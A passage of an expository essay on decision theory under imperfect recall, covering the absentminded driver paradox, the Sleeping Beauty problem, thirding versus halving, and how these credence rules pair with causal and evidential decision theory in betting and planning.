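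*The Absentminded Driver* (2008), a draft by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, raises further difficulties. Schwarz says that if the first exit also led to a motel worth 1, no plan would meet the two conditions. This is a mistake, because the driver's payoff would then change with b at a rate proportional to 3 − 6c, so driving on with probability ½ is stable, and it is also the best plan. Another objection is harder to meet. In the original problem, the driver should use ⅔ only if he is already confident that he uses ⅔ at the other exit, and in that case every option is equally good. Nothing at the exit then makes him choose ⅔ over any other number, so it is unclear where his confidence comes from. A driver who is carrying out a plan can explain his confidence, since he chose ⅔ in the bar for a reason, but a driver who has only the calculation at the exit can't.

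### What the driver may take himself to be choosing

Piccione and Rubinstein sort the other replies by whether there is a planning stage and whether the driver can control what he will do later. Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, which redraws the tree, allows no planning and no control beyond the present exit. Battigalli allows planning, but lets the driver change his later behaviour only at information sets that the old plan would never have reached. The second exit is not one of these, so the driver again controls only the exit he is at. In Halpern's version the driver can choose for the rest of the trip, but he assumes that any reconsidering takes place at the first exit, so he is in the same position as in the bar. All three approaches lead to ⅔.

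Piccione and Rubinstein find Halpern's assumption hard to justify. A driver who wants to change his plan may be able to infer that he is at the first exit, since he would have changed it at the first opportunity. But then a driver who is content with his plan should draw some inference too, and it is not clear why that inference should rule out the second exit.

The economist Bart Lipman described a different view, in which the driver assumes that the strategy he picks now will also govern any later exit. This reasoning leads to 4/9. Lipman objected to the idea that there is one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation, and Piccione and Rubinstein agree. They reply that if control over a later exit requires a "mysterious psychic process", then so does the belief that a change of mind now is no evidence of what one will do when the same circumstances return.

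They develop the point with a computer program that the driver runs at each exit to find the rational probability of driving on. Once it gives its answer, he can type Y to carry it out, or N to replace the program with one that always drives on with some stated probability. Typing Y can be worth less to him than typing N, even if the program's answer is rational. If the answer is ⅔ and the alternative is ⅓, then by the calculation above, N is worth 9/5 to him and Y only 8/5, assuming that he typed Y at any earlier exit. The only answer he would never want to replace is 4/9.

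The driver is only assuming that he typed Y earlier. Someone disposed to type N will always do so at the first exit, because the program first makes the offer there, and will then drive on with probability ⅓ at each exit, for an expected payoff of 4 × ⅓ − 3 × 1/9 = 1. A driver disposed to type Y earns 4/3. N would be worth 9/5 to a driver who normally types Y and makes a single exception, but a driver who reasons his way to N at one exit will do so at any exit. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that one can build other tests that 4/9 fails. They also write in the original paper that commitment to the best plan "is obviously the normative rule of behavior", so their disagreement with the replies is about how to explain the rule.

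In *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), Rabinowicz accepts that the driver evaluates strategies differently on the road than in the bar, but argues that he is in no real danger of abandoning his plan. At an exit, he may already have passed the other one, so he can no longer be sure of carrying out a whole strategy and has no reason to act on a new ranking of whole strategies. *The Puzzle of the Absent-Minded Driver is Not about Absent-Mindedness* (Spohn 2025) instead traces the usual solution to a symmetry assumption about beliefs. On this account, the solution follows from how the driver's beliefs about "this exit" have to fit together with his beliefs about the first and second exits.

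Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, go further and argue that the driver does learn something at an exit. They divide the trip into two periods and combine each with the three destinations, giving six possibilities. For each destination, the two periods are equally likely. When the driver sees an exit, he can rule out the possibility that it is the second period and he has already turned off into the disastrous area. After updating on this in the standard way, they find that his expected payoff from using a single probability p for both exits is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is greatest at about p = 0.53.

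Milano and Perea defend the update with a Dutch strategy, a set of bets offered partly before and partly during the trip. The driver accepts each bet when it is offered, but together they lose him money wherever he ends up. Suppose his plan gives him probability s of avoiding the disastrous area. Milano and Perea prove that he is safe from such bets only if he raises this probability to 2s/(1 + s) when he sees an exit. For the best plan, s is 2/3 and the raised probability is 4/5.

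This is a good argument about belief, but it doesn't favour 0.53 over ⅔. A driver who gives 3/5 to being at the first exit already has a credence of 4/5 in avoiding the disastrous area, so Aumann and colleagues use the same beliefs. They differ from Milano and Perea over the choice that follows. Milano and Perea have the driver choose one probability for both exits, but when he considers a bet, they have him count only the present exit because he doesn't control his decision at the other. If he treated driving on the same way, he would be back at ⅔. One commenter on Dai's post derives the same formula and explains that maximising it goes wrong because a trip past both exits involves two decisions but only one payoff, which the formula counts twice. Milano and Perea themselves note that a driver who could bind himself in the bar would choose ⅔ and then regret it at an exit, and they conclude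 that neither commitment seems rational.

In a second model, absentmindedness means that the driver may fail to notice an exit and so drive past it even if he meant to leave. If he plans to leave, he gets home when he misses only the first exit and reaches the motel when he misses both. When he sees an exit, he learns that he will not miss both. This doesn't change his preference, because his plan makes no difference if he misses both. The conflict disappears because the driver now has ordinary uncertainty about his own lapses and no longer has to wonder which of two identical exits he is facing.

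The table compares these ways of choosing by what they earn, on average, for a driver who uses the resulting probability at every exit.

| What the driver does at an exit | Probability of driving on | Payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the plan from the bar | ⅔ | 1.33 |
| Chooses for this exit only, taking the other choice as given | ⅔ | 1.33 |
| Re-chooses for the rest of the trip, believing that he has kept to the best plan so far | ⅓ | 1.00 |
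| Does the same, but requires belief and strategy to agree | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Chooses one probability for both exits and lets his belief vary with it | 0.53 | 1.28 |

Several of these rows also depend on two further disputes: how to divide belief between the exits, and whether to follow causal or evidential decision theory (CDT or EDT). Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, combines two answers to each and finds that all four combinations treat the driver differently. For instance, if the driver can't randomise and follows CDT, he finds leaving more attractive the more confident he is that he drives on, and he may end up undecided. If he follows EDT instead, he drives on, because he expects to do the same at both exits.

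### Drivers in the laboratory

Huck and Müller's experimental support for ⅔ came from pairs in which each person made only one of the driver's choices. It is therefore evidence about whether people settle on a stable plan when they control one exit, but it can't show whether a single person abandons a plan. Deck and Sarangi say that people in experiments seem to like giving others a chance to decide, which would make them drive on more often than they would alone.

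Deck and Sarangi tried to make individual people forget. They gave 54 students at the University of Arkansas handheld computers, often in noisy places such as the student union. In each of 30 five-second periods, a student saw a road map with a dollar payoff at each of two exits and at the end of the road, and chose to exit or stay while also matching a letter for ten cents. Each of the 15 maps appeared twice, never in consecutive periods. The first choice counted for the first exit and the second choice for the second exit. The students then had to pick out the maps they had seen from a mix of old and new ones. Finally, they planned by entering one instruction, exit or stay, that applied to both exits of a map.

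Students mostly forgot which maps they had seen. Excluding the maps from the first and last periods, which people remember best, they correctly classified an average of 7.53 of 14 maps as seen or unseen, compared with 7 by guessing. They also tended to remember maps they had not seen, saying they had seen 57 percent of the maps when they had seen 43 percent. They understood the task, since they did much better than chance on maps where the best payoff was at the first exit or at the end of the road.

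The important maps are those with the best payoff at the second exit. The first two in the table reproduce the paradox, because the best fixed plan is to stay, but a student who thinks the two exits are equally likely does better by leaving. The map with payoffs 1, 5 and 2 is the driver's problem with 1 added to every payoff. On the other two maps, staying is better by both calculations.

| Payoffs (first exit, second exit, end) | Took the first exit | Took the second exit | Stayed to the end |
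|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | 65% | 14% | 22% |
| 2, 5, 3 | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| 1, 4, 3 | 36% | 20% | 43% |
| 2, 5, 4 | 64% | 18% | 18% |

On the paradox maps, most students took the first exit, which had the lowest payoff. The best randomised plans would have sent only 33 percent of them there on the first map and 25 percent on the second. More than half (54 percent on the first map and 57 percent on the second) later planned to stay on the road on the same map where they had taken the first exit. Deck and Sarangi conclude that a substantial number of people get caught in the paradox.

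That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. On the map with payoffs 2, 5 and 4, a student who thinks the exits equally likely expects 3.50 from leaving and 4 from staying, so there is no paradox, yet 64 percent took the first exit. Deck and Sarangi call this perplexing and suggest false memory as one possible cause, although that should have affected the other maps too. Whatever made students leave there may also have made them leave on the paradox maps. The comparison with the planning phase is also uneven, because a student could exit on one viewing and stay on the other but could plan only a single action for both exits. Students who wanted to plan a random mixture had no way to enter it.

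## Assign probabilities after memory loss or copying

The driver's credence of 3/5 in being at the first exit came from counting visits to exits. The same counting gives Sleeping Beauty a credence of 1/3 in heads, because one waking in three follows heads. But Beauty knows that the coin is fair, and waking up seems to give her no reason to move her credence in heads away from 1/2. The standard rule for revising beliefs doesn't settle which credence is right, because it does not fit agents who forget or lose track of the time.

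### Where the standard rule fails

The standard rule is *conditionalization*. An agent who learns E, and nothing more, should set its credence in any claim A to its earlier credence in A given E:

new credence in A = P(A and E) / P(E).

For example, someone who learns that a fair die landed on an even number should raise her credence in a six from 1/6 to (1/6)/(1/2), or 1/3.

Conditionalization assumes that evidence only accumulates. If P(A) is 1, then P(A and E) equals P(E) for any E, so the new credence in A is also 1, and an agent who follows the rule can never lose a certainty. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, discusses a diner who is eating spaghetti and will later forget it, remembering only that he has spaghetti one night in ten. His later credence that he ate spaghetti that night should be about 0.1, but conditionalizing can't lower it from 1.

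The rule also assumes that the truth of what the agent learns does not depend on the time or the person. Suppose you are sure it is noon, then see on a clock that it is 12:01. You gave 12:01 a credence of 0, so the formula divides by zero. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, traces this failure to sentences such as "it is 12:01", which are true at one moment and false at the next.

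Titelbaum uses the name Relevance-Limiting Thesis for the idea that learning only where or when you are never justifies changing a belief about what the world is like. In one example, a woman alone at home in the dark watches a film she knows by heart. As it plays, she learns only that time has passed, so she seems to have no reason to change her mind about anything except the time. If the thesis is true, Beauty should keep her probability of heads at 1/2.

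### The traveller to Shangri-La

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised a case in which someone should apparently give up a certainty although nothing has gone wrong with his memory. Guardians toss a fair coin to choose which of two paths a traveller will take to Shangri-La. On heads, he goes by the mountains and arrives remembering them. On tails, he goes by the sea, but the guardians then replace his memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. He knows the arrangement from the start.

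Suppose the coin lands heads. While the traveler is walking through the mountains, he is certain that it did. When he arrives, he remembers the mountains, but he would remember them whichever way he had come, so his credence in heads should apparently drop to 1/2, even though nobody has tampered with his memory. He can no longer rely on that memory because his memory of the other path would have been erased if he had taken it.

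The case also counts against Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which one's credence now should equal the credence one expects to have later. The traveller in the mountains knows that when he arrives he will have credence 1/2 that he came through the mountains, but it would be absurd for him to doubt now that he is in them. Briggs proves a restricted version of the principle, which holds, roughly, for an agent who is certain of updating by conditionalization and of receiving only true evidence. This version does not apply to the traveller, because he knows that he is about to lose a certainty.

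Some philosophers deny that the traveller's confidence that he came by the mountains should drop to 1/2. In the talk *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, Schwarz asks whether people should fit their beliefs only to the evidence they have now, or whether their earlier evidence also matters. In *What if I went by the Sea?*, Schwarz argues that memories the traveller would have on either path are irrelevant to which path he took, so he should discard them and keep his earlier belief. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, holds that a person can retain facts about the past as evidence, without inferring them from how things now seem. This defence works only if the belief survives the journey. If the guardians also implant a belief in the mountains, a traveller who came by sea will be just as sure, wrongly, that he came by the mountains.

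A common repair is to ignore yesterday's credences and apply a fixed starting set of probabilities, an "ur-prior", to all the evidence the agent has at the time. Meacham examines versions of this approach in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*. Forgetting then needs no special treatment. The traveller gives heads 1/2 because his present evidence is that he has arrived with memories of the mountains, which was certain to happen on either path.

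### Elga's third and Lewis's half

Beauty's case is harder than the traveller's. Spohn observes in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location* (2017) that Beauty is uncertain what time it is, forgets, and foresees on Sunday how her own beliefs will change.

Elga argues for 1/3 in two steps. First, if Beauty learned on waking that the coin fell tails, she would know that it was either Monday or Tuesday. The two days would feel the same, and every fact about the world would be the same in both cases, so she should find them equally likely. Her credences in "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" must therefore also be equal before she learns anything.

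Now suppose that she learned instead that it was Monday. The researchers need the coin only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday, so they can toss it on Monday night, and the timing of the toss should make no difference to her beliefs. Her credence that a fair coin tossed that night will land heads is surely 1/2. So "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" are also equally likely, and all three possibilities must have credence 1/3.

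Briggs reports two objections to the first step, both from Weatherson. Nobody can spread credence evenly over infinitely many identical moments if probabilities add up in the usual way, and a person who has no idea where she is may not be entitled to exact odds. Even without this step, credence in heads must be below 1/2 if "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" have equal credence and Tuesday has any.

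In his 2001 reply to Elga, David Lewis accepted the first step but held that only new, relevant evidence should change Beauty's credence in heads. She knew on Sunday that she would wake, so waking gives her no such evidence and her credence should stay at 1/2. She divides the other half equally between the two tails wakings, giving each 1/4. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out the Tuesday waking, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3.

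This means that she should be 2/3 confident that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed will land heads. Lewis accepted this, holding that knowing it is Monday gives her evidence about the coin beyond its known chance. Many people find this hard to believe. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, adds that she can already foresee the rise to 2/3 on Sunday, and that she knows what day it is when it happens. Uncertainty about the time therefore cannot excuse her violation of Reflection.

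A *double halver* avoids this by staying at 1/2 on both occasions. Briggs explains the position by separating beliefs about how likely each possible world is from beliefs about where one is within a world. Only evidence that rules out whole worlds changes the probabilities of worlds. "It is Monday" rules out neither the heads world nor the tails world, so heads stays at 1/2, and the 1/4 assigned to "tails and Tuesday" moves to "tails and Monday".

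*Revealing the Beauty behind the Sleeping Beauty Problem* (Mariolis, 2014) defends this result with an imaginary lottery. If someone drew one waking at random from each run of the experiment, 3/4 of the draws would be Mondays, and 2/3 of those would come from heads runs. Learning that such a draw was a Monday would therefore favour heads. But every run contains a Monday waking, so hearing "it is Monday" is not learning the result of a draw. This is a good reason to reject 2/3, but it makes Mariolis's position awkward, because he uses the same random draw to model Beauty's uncertainty when she first wakes.

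### Updating when certainties come and go

Titelbaum offers a more general method. His framework lists what the agent is certain of at each moment of interest. Conditionalizing from one moment to another is safe if the agent has lost no certainties in between and can replace every sentence whose truth changes over time, such as "today is sunny", with one whose truth stays fixed, such as "Monday is sunny". If the agent has lost certainties, one can instead conditionalize from an earlier moment, before the agent had them. The traveller who walked through the mountains is no longer certain of his route when he arrives, so his credence on arrival should be conditionalized from before the toss. Since then he has learned only that he arrived with memories of the mountains, which he expected either way, so his credence that he came through the mountains is still 1/2.

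Beauty knows the date on Sunday and again on Monday, after someone tells her the day. At those times she can express all her beliefs without words like "today". In those terms, she learns nothing about the coin in between, so her credence in heads should be 1/2 both times. Between waking on Monday and hearing the day, she loses no certainty and learns that it is Monday. So on waking, her credence in heads given that it is Monday must already be 1/2. Her credence in heads given that it is Tuesday is 0. Since she doesn't know which day it is, her overall credence in heads must be between 0 and 1/2.

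This argument rules out 1/2 without using frequencies, bets or a principle of indifference, though it does not give exactly 1/3. It also contradicts the Relevance-Limiting Thesis. To defend the halver answer, Lewis would deny that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 after she hears what day it is, and a double halver would deny that she may conditionalize on "it is Monday".

### The three rules as formulas

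Let P(w) be the ordinary probability of a possible world w before the experiment starts. Let n(w) be the number of moments in w at which the agent has exactly its present evidence, and N(w) the number of all moments in w that it counts as ones it might have been at. Each rule gives every world a weight:

- thirding: P(w) × n(w)
- single halving: P(w) × n(w)/N(w)
- double halving: P(w) if n(w) is at least 1, and otherwise 0.

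Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the credence. When Beauty wakes, n and N are both 1 for heads and 2 for tails. Thirding gives heads a weight of ½ and tails a weight of 1, so the credence in heads is 1/3. Single halving gives ½ × 1/1 and ½ × 2/2, and double halving gives ½ and ½, so the credence in heads is 1/2 under both. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, n falls to 1 for tails, but N is still 2. The weights are then ½ and ½ under thirding and double halving, which makes the credence in heads 1/2, and ½ and ¼ under single halving, which makes it 2/3.

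*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* explains the difference between thirding and single halving by splitting the calculation into two questions: how likely was I to exist in this world, and, if I did, how likely was I to be at a moment like this one? Single halving follows if I was equally sure to exist in every world that has anyone in it. Thirding follows if my chance of existing was proportional to N(w), because N(w) then cancels out. A double halver rejects the second question, on the grounds that I was bound to be whoever I am.

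The formulas apply to copying as well as forgetting. Bostrom's incubator creates one person on heads and two on tails, and the formulas give a newly created person the same credences as Beauty. Unlike Beauty, she had no credence the day before, so a halver has to argue from the ordinary probability of the coin. If she learns that she is in the first room, single halving raises her credence in heads, the world with fewer people, to 2/3. The Doomsday Argument uses the same reasoning to claim that learning you are among the first so many billion humans is a reason to expect humanity to end sooner.

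Single halving has an extra difficulty because its answer depends on which moments we choose to include in N(w). Suppose Beauty also counts the ordinary waking on Wednesday, when the experiment is over. N is then 2 for heads and 3 for tails, the weights are 1/2 × 1/2 and 1/2 × 2/3, and her credence in heads becomes 3/7. The more ordinary moments she includes, the closer her credence gets to 1/3. Thirding and double halving avoid this problem because they do not use N.

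### The coloured paper

In Titelbaum's *Technicolor Beauty*, a friend of Beauty's also rolls a fair die while the researchers toss their coin. If the result is odd, the friend leaves a red piece of paper where Beauty will see it on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday. If it is even, blue comes first. When Beauty wakes and sees red, the colour seems to have nothing to do with the coin.

There are four equally likely worlds: heads or tails, each with red first or blue first. When Beauty sees red paper, she can rule out heads with blue first, since she would then have slept through it. A double halver keeps the other three worlds equally likely, so her credence in heads is 1/3, as it would have been if she had seen blue. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) shows that a single halver's credence stays at 1/2, because the red waking is her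 only one in the heads world and one of two in each tails world.

| Beauty's evidence | Thirding | Single halving | Double halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wakes | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| She wakes and hears that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| She wakes and sees red paper | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Briggs credits Stalnaker with the observation that Beauty doesn't need a friend, because she could take a coin to bed and toss it ten times whenever she wakes. The chance of getting the same sequence on both days is 1 in 1,024, so a double halver who looks at her results ends up very close to 1/3. The double halver's 1/2 holds only for wakings that match perfectly, and in practice two wakings always differ in some way like this.

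A double halver can defend assigning heads a probability of 1/3 in Technicolor Beauty. "I am awake on the day of the red paper" is a fact about the world, with probability 1 on tails and 1/2 on heads, so ordinary conditionalization gives 1/3. It is hard to defend answering 1/3 in this case but 1/2 when there is no paper.

Conitzer's *Devastating Example* raises a worse problem for double halvers. The researchers toss two fair coins, and Beauty wakes on both days however they land. She is shown the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell which one she is looking at. She sees heads. Her confidence that the two coins match ought to be 1/2, because seeing one coin gives her no evidence about whether they match. But a double halver rules out only the world with two tails. That leaves three equally likely worlds, and the coins match in one of them, so her answer is 1/3.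 It would also be 1/3 if she had seen tails. If someone then tells her what day it is, she goes back to 1/2. She can foresee this change too, and she neither sleeps nor forgets anything while it happens.

Thirding gives 1/2 for a match here, because two of the four wakings at which she sees heads are in the world with two heads. Single halving also gives 1/2. Conitzer then changes the experiment so that Beauty sleeps through any day whose coin landed tails. When she wakes and sees heads, thirding still gives 1/2 but single halving now gives 1/3, although nothing has changed on the days when she sees heads. A single halver's credence therefore depends on whether she would have been awake in circumstances she knows she is not in.

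### Is waking up news?

These examples count against particular versions of halving, but they don't refute the idea behind it, that a person who learns nothing new about a coin should not change her mind about it. Elga agrees that Beauty learns nothing new, in the sense that waking rules out no possible world. On Monday she hasn't lost any memories yet either. In his view, the change is that her credence in heads now depends on what day it is. On Sunday, it would have been the same whatever the time was. On waking, it is 1/2 if today is Monday and 0 if today is Tuesday, and with credence 2/3 in Monday the weighted average is 1/3.

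Arntzenius pointed out that Lewis's argument also assumes that Beauty has lost no information since Sunday. On Sunday she knew what day it was, but when she wakes she doesn't. A halver can answer that losing track of the date is normally no reason to change one's probability for a coin toss. That is true of someone whose watch has stopped, but in Beauty's case the coin determines how many days she is awake.

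Thirders have to explain why Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday when she can foresee that it will be 1/3 on Monday. Conitzer thinks it is unfair to judge the thirder view by Monday alone, because she can't distinguish Monday from Tuesday. If she could notice on Tuesday that she was still asleep, she would be certain of heads. Her expected credence would then be 1/3 on Monday and ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 1 = 2/3 on Tuesday, which averages to 1/2, the same as on Sunday.

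The other well-known argument for 1/3 uses long-run frequency. If the researchers repeat the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings follow heads. Groisman (2008), in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*, compares this with a machine that tosses a fair coin and puts one green ball in a box on heads and two red balls on tails. After 1,000 tosses, the box holds about 500 green balls and 1,000 red ones. The chance that a toss adds a green ball is 1/2, and the chance of drawing a green ball from the box is 1/3. Groisman concludes that 1/2 and 1/3 answer questions about different events, a toss and a waking, so Beauty has no belief to revise.

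This explains why both answers are attractive, but Groisman is still a thirder about Beauty's credence, because he holds that the researchers' question to her is about the waking. Mariolis objects that the frequency argument counts every waking, even when two come from the same run of the experiment. If one waking were chosen at random from each run, half of the chosen wakings would follow heads. The frequency of heads is therefore 1/3 per waking and 1/2 per experiment, and repeating the experiment can't by itself show which one Beauty's credence should match.

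Peter Lewis (2010), in *Credence and self-location*, argues that Beauty's credence that the coin landed heads should be 1/2, but her credence that it landed heads and today is Monday should be 1/3. Once awake, she knows that either both claims are true or neither is, which would normally require equal credences. Lewis answers that a claim about the world is not just a special kind of claim about one's place in it, so the usual rules for comparing the two do not apply.

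### Scoring beliefs by their accuracy

A credence can also be judged solely by how close it is to the truth. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.8 in heads scores 0.04 if the coin landed heads and 0.64 if it landed tails. The philosophers Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton proposed using expected inaccuracy to decide between halving and thirding, and Briggs develops the idea.

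Let h be Beauty's credence in heads each time she wakes. If the coin lands heads, she is wrong by (1 − h)² once. If it lands tails, she is wrong by h² twice. Adding up her errors gives an expected total of

½(1 − h)² + ½ × 2h²,

which is smallest at h = 1/3, where it equals 1/3. At h = 1/2 it is 3/8. If the errors in each world are averaged instead, tails counts h² only once, and the expected score is

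½(1 − h)² + ½h²,

which is smallest at h = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. At h = 1/3 it is 5/18, or about 0.28.

The accuracy argument doesn't settle the dispute either, unless there is a separate reason to count a mistake twice when Beauty makes it on two days. Briggs argues that this depends on one's decision theory. A causal decision theorist should add up the errors, because being wrong on Monday does not cause Beauty to be wrong on Tuesday, while an evidential decision theorist should average them, because being wrong on one day is conclusive evidence of being wrong on the other. Schwarz connects the dispute to whether there are norms for how beliefs should change over time. If there are, Beauty should be a halver, and if her beliefs should depend only on her present evidence, she should be a thirder.

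## Match the probabilities with a rule for choosing

To decide whether to buy the coupon that pays 1 on tails, Beauty needs both her 2/3 credence in tails and an assumption about what she does at her other waking, if there is one. Under CDT she treats that choice as fixed, and under EDT she expects it to match her current one. Combining either credence in tails (1/2 or 2/3) with either rule gives four ways to price the coupon.

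### Four prices for one coupon

Let t be Beauty's credence in tails when she wakes, and x the price of the coupon. Under CDT, what she does at the other waking adds the same amount to both options, so it doesn't affect her choice. Buying now pays 1 with probability t and costs x, so the expected gain is t − x. She therefore buys at any price below t, which is 2/3 for a thirder and 1/2 for a halver.

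Under EDT, if she buys now she expects to buy at every waking. On heads she loses x once, and on tails she gains 1 − x twice. Her expected gain is

−(1 − t)x + 2t(1 − x) = 2t − (1 + t)x,

so she buys at any price below 2t/(1 + t). That is 2/3 for a halver and 4/5 for a thirder.

The evening before, she can work out her average profit from always buying. She loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails, so she averages 1 − 3x/2 per experiment, which is positive at any price x below 2/3.

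| Pairing | Highest price she pays | Where it departs from the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding with CDT | 2/3 | Nowhere |
| Halving with EDT | 2/3 | Nowhere |
| Halving with CDT | 1/2 | At 0.60 she refuses, and forgoes 0.10 per experiment |
| Thirding with EDT | 4/5 | At 0.70 she buys, and loses 0.05 per experiment |

Beauty should therefore buy at the passer-by's price of 0.60 if she wants the most money in total. This condition matters for EDT because its price assumes that she counts Tuesday's winnings as her own. Single and double halvers don't need separate rows because both give heads a probability of 1/2 when Beauty wakes, before she learns what day it is.

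### Why two of the pairings agree

Suppose a world has probability P, Beauty wakes n times in it, and each purchase there gains her X. Thirding multiplies the world's weight by n. EDT multiplies the payoff by n, because she expects to make the purchase n times. Thirding with CDT and halving with EDT therefore both add P × n × X to the sum that decides whether she buys. Halving with CDT adds only P × X. Thirding with EDT counts n in both the probability and the payoff, and so adds P × n² × X. The tails world then counts four times as much as the heads world, so she will pay up to 4/5.

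The two successful pairings lead to the same decision about whether to buy, but the expected gains differ. At a price of 0.60, a thirder who follows CDT expects to gain about 0.067 from this purchase, while a halver who follows EDT expects to gain 0.10 from the whole experiment. The second figure is 1.5 times the first because there are 1.5 wakings per experiment on average.

Arntzenius pointed out in 2002 that a halver need not bet as if each coupon stood alone, and compared Beauty's two wakings to the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Briggs reaches the same conclusion by calculation, using a bet in which Beauty wins a little over 10 on heads and loses a little under 10 on tails each time she accepts. A halver who follows CDT accepts the bet, while one who follows EDT refuses because she expects to lose twice on tails.

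Briggs then proves the general case, for any number of possible worlds and any number of wakings in each. A follower of CDT who thirds and a follower of EDT who halves accept the same bets. The proof assumes that the agent is certain she bets the same way at all the moments she can't tell apart, that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the thing she is betting on, and that accepting it brings no gain or loss beyond the stated payoff. Briggs takes this result, like the accuracy scores, to favour thirding for causal decision theorists and halving for evidential ones. Causal decision theorists who halve and evidential ones who third lose money on suitably chosen sets of bets.

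Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* reaches a similar result for *additive games*, where each choice adds its own amount to the total. In these games a thirder who follows CDT earns as much as the best plan, but a halver who follows CDT sometimes earns less.

Unlike the CDT half of the equivalence, the EDT half depends on the wakings being identical. Suppose Beauty's friend leaves the red and blue papers again. A double halver who sees red has credence 1/3 in heads. If she also expects that she would buy on seeing blue, buying gains her −x/3 + (2/3) × 2(1 − x), so she will pay up to 4/5. The colours make her count the second waking twice, as a thirder who follows EDT does, although they give her no useful information. She could return to 2/3 by treating her choice on the red day as no evidence about her choice on the blue day, but this is hard to justify because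 she reasons in the same way on both days. Conitzer's set of losing bets against EDT, which works against both halvers and thirders, also uses wakings that are symmetrical but not identical. A thirder who follows CDT still pays up to 2/3, whatever the colour of the paper.

The implications of these results for belief are less clear. Beauty can repair a losing pairing by changing either her credence or her rule, and she can't tell from the losses which one to change. Schwarz goes further in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* and argues that a halver is not irrational just because someone can find bets that together lose her money. Briggs does give one argument for thirding that doesn't involve money: irrelevant details such as coloured paper don't change a thirder's credence. Since thirding pairs with CDT, anyone persuaded by this has some reason to prefer CDT too.

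### From Beauty to any decision tree

Betting on a coin is a special case because what Beauty buys on Monday doesn't affect whether she wakes on Tuesday, whereas the driver's choice at one exit affects whether he reaches the next. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's 2022 working paper, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*, covers both kinds of problem and builds on Piccione and Rubinstein's original proof. Tewolde and colleagues restate and reprove the working paper's main results.

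The results concern two kinds of stable strategy. A strategy is a *CDT equilibrium* if, at each information set it reaches, it uses only the actions with the highest expected payoff when the agent divides its credence by thirding and holds its other choices fixed, including those at other points in the same set. A strategy is an *EDT equilibrium* if the agent can't improve its expected payoff by changing its lottery over actions, when it uses double halving and assumes that it makes the same change at every point in the set. In both cases, the agent assumes that it follows the strategy at all its other information sets.

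The CDT result relates two quantities. One is the value of an action to an agent at an information set, under CDT with thirding. The other is the rate at which the whole plan's payoff rises as the plan gives that action more probability. They are linked by the *visit frequency*, the average number of times a run passes through the information set, which is 1.5 for Beauty:

rate of change of the plan's payoff = visit frequency × value of the action.

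To see why, we can write the plan's payoff as a sum over all the paths a run can take, with each path's payoff multiplied by the probabilities of the choices along it. If we raise the probability of action a by a tiny amount ε at every point in the information set, the term for a path that uses a there once changes in proportion to ε. The term for a path that uses it twice also includes a change in proportion to ε², which is negligible. So, to a first approximation, changing the plan everywhere has the same effect as changing it at one point at a time and adding up the results. Each point contributes the probability that a run passes through it, times the payoff from taking a there and following the plan afterwards. Thirding gives each point a credence equal to that probability divided by the visit frequency, so the sum is the visit frequency times the CDT value of a.

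If a best plan sometimes uses a, but another action b has a higher CDT value, then the plan's payoff rises faster with the probability of b than with that of a. Moving a little probability from a to b would then improve the plan. But a best plan can't be improved, so every best plan is a CDT equilibrium.

Let d be the driver's probability of driving on and e his probability of leaving, treated as separate variables. His plan is worth 4de + d², which rises with d at a rate of 4e + 2d and with e at a rate of 4d. At d = ⅔ and e = ⅓, both rates are 8/3. He visits an average of 1 + ⅔ = 5/3 exits per trip. Dividing 8/3 by 5/3 gives 8/5, the value Aumann, Hart and Perry calculated for both driving on and leaving.

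The EDT result has a simpler proof. Under double halving, the probability of a path, given that the agent is at an information set, is the path's ordinary probability divided by the probability that a run reaches the set. The agent's choices at the set can't change the probability of reaching it, because the first arrival comes before any of them. Changing the lottery at the set also has no effect on paths that never reach it. The EDT value of a lottery is therefore the expected payoff of the whole plan with that lottery in it, minus a constant and divided by a constant. The same lotteries maximize both, so every best plan is an EDT equilibrium.

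The driver is certain to reach an exit, so the dividing constant is 1 and there is nothing to subtract. At an exit, his EDT value for driving on with probability p is therefore 4p − 3p², the same as in the bar, and he chooses p = ⅔. A driver who follows CDT with thirding values the trip differently at an exit than in the bar.

The mismatched pairings fail here as well. Halving divides the probability of a trip that reaches both exits equally between them, so a driver who drives on with probability c gives 1 − c/2 to being at the first exit. Under CDT, driving on is then worth (1 − c/2)(4 − 3c) + c/2 and leaving is worth 2c. These are equal when c is about 0.74, which earns 1.32 per trip. Thirding with EDT gives c = 0.53, as Milano and Perea derived, and earns 1.28. Both fall slightly short of the 1.33 that the best plan earns.

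Of the two good pairings, only the one with EDT gives a stable plan to the driver who can't randomise. The CDT proof relies on shifting small amounts of probability between actions, which he can't do, while the EDT proof only requires comparing the available lotteries.

### Equilibria that are not best plans

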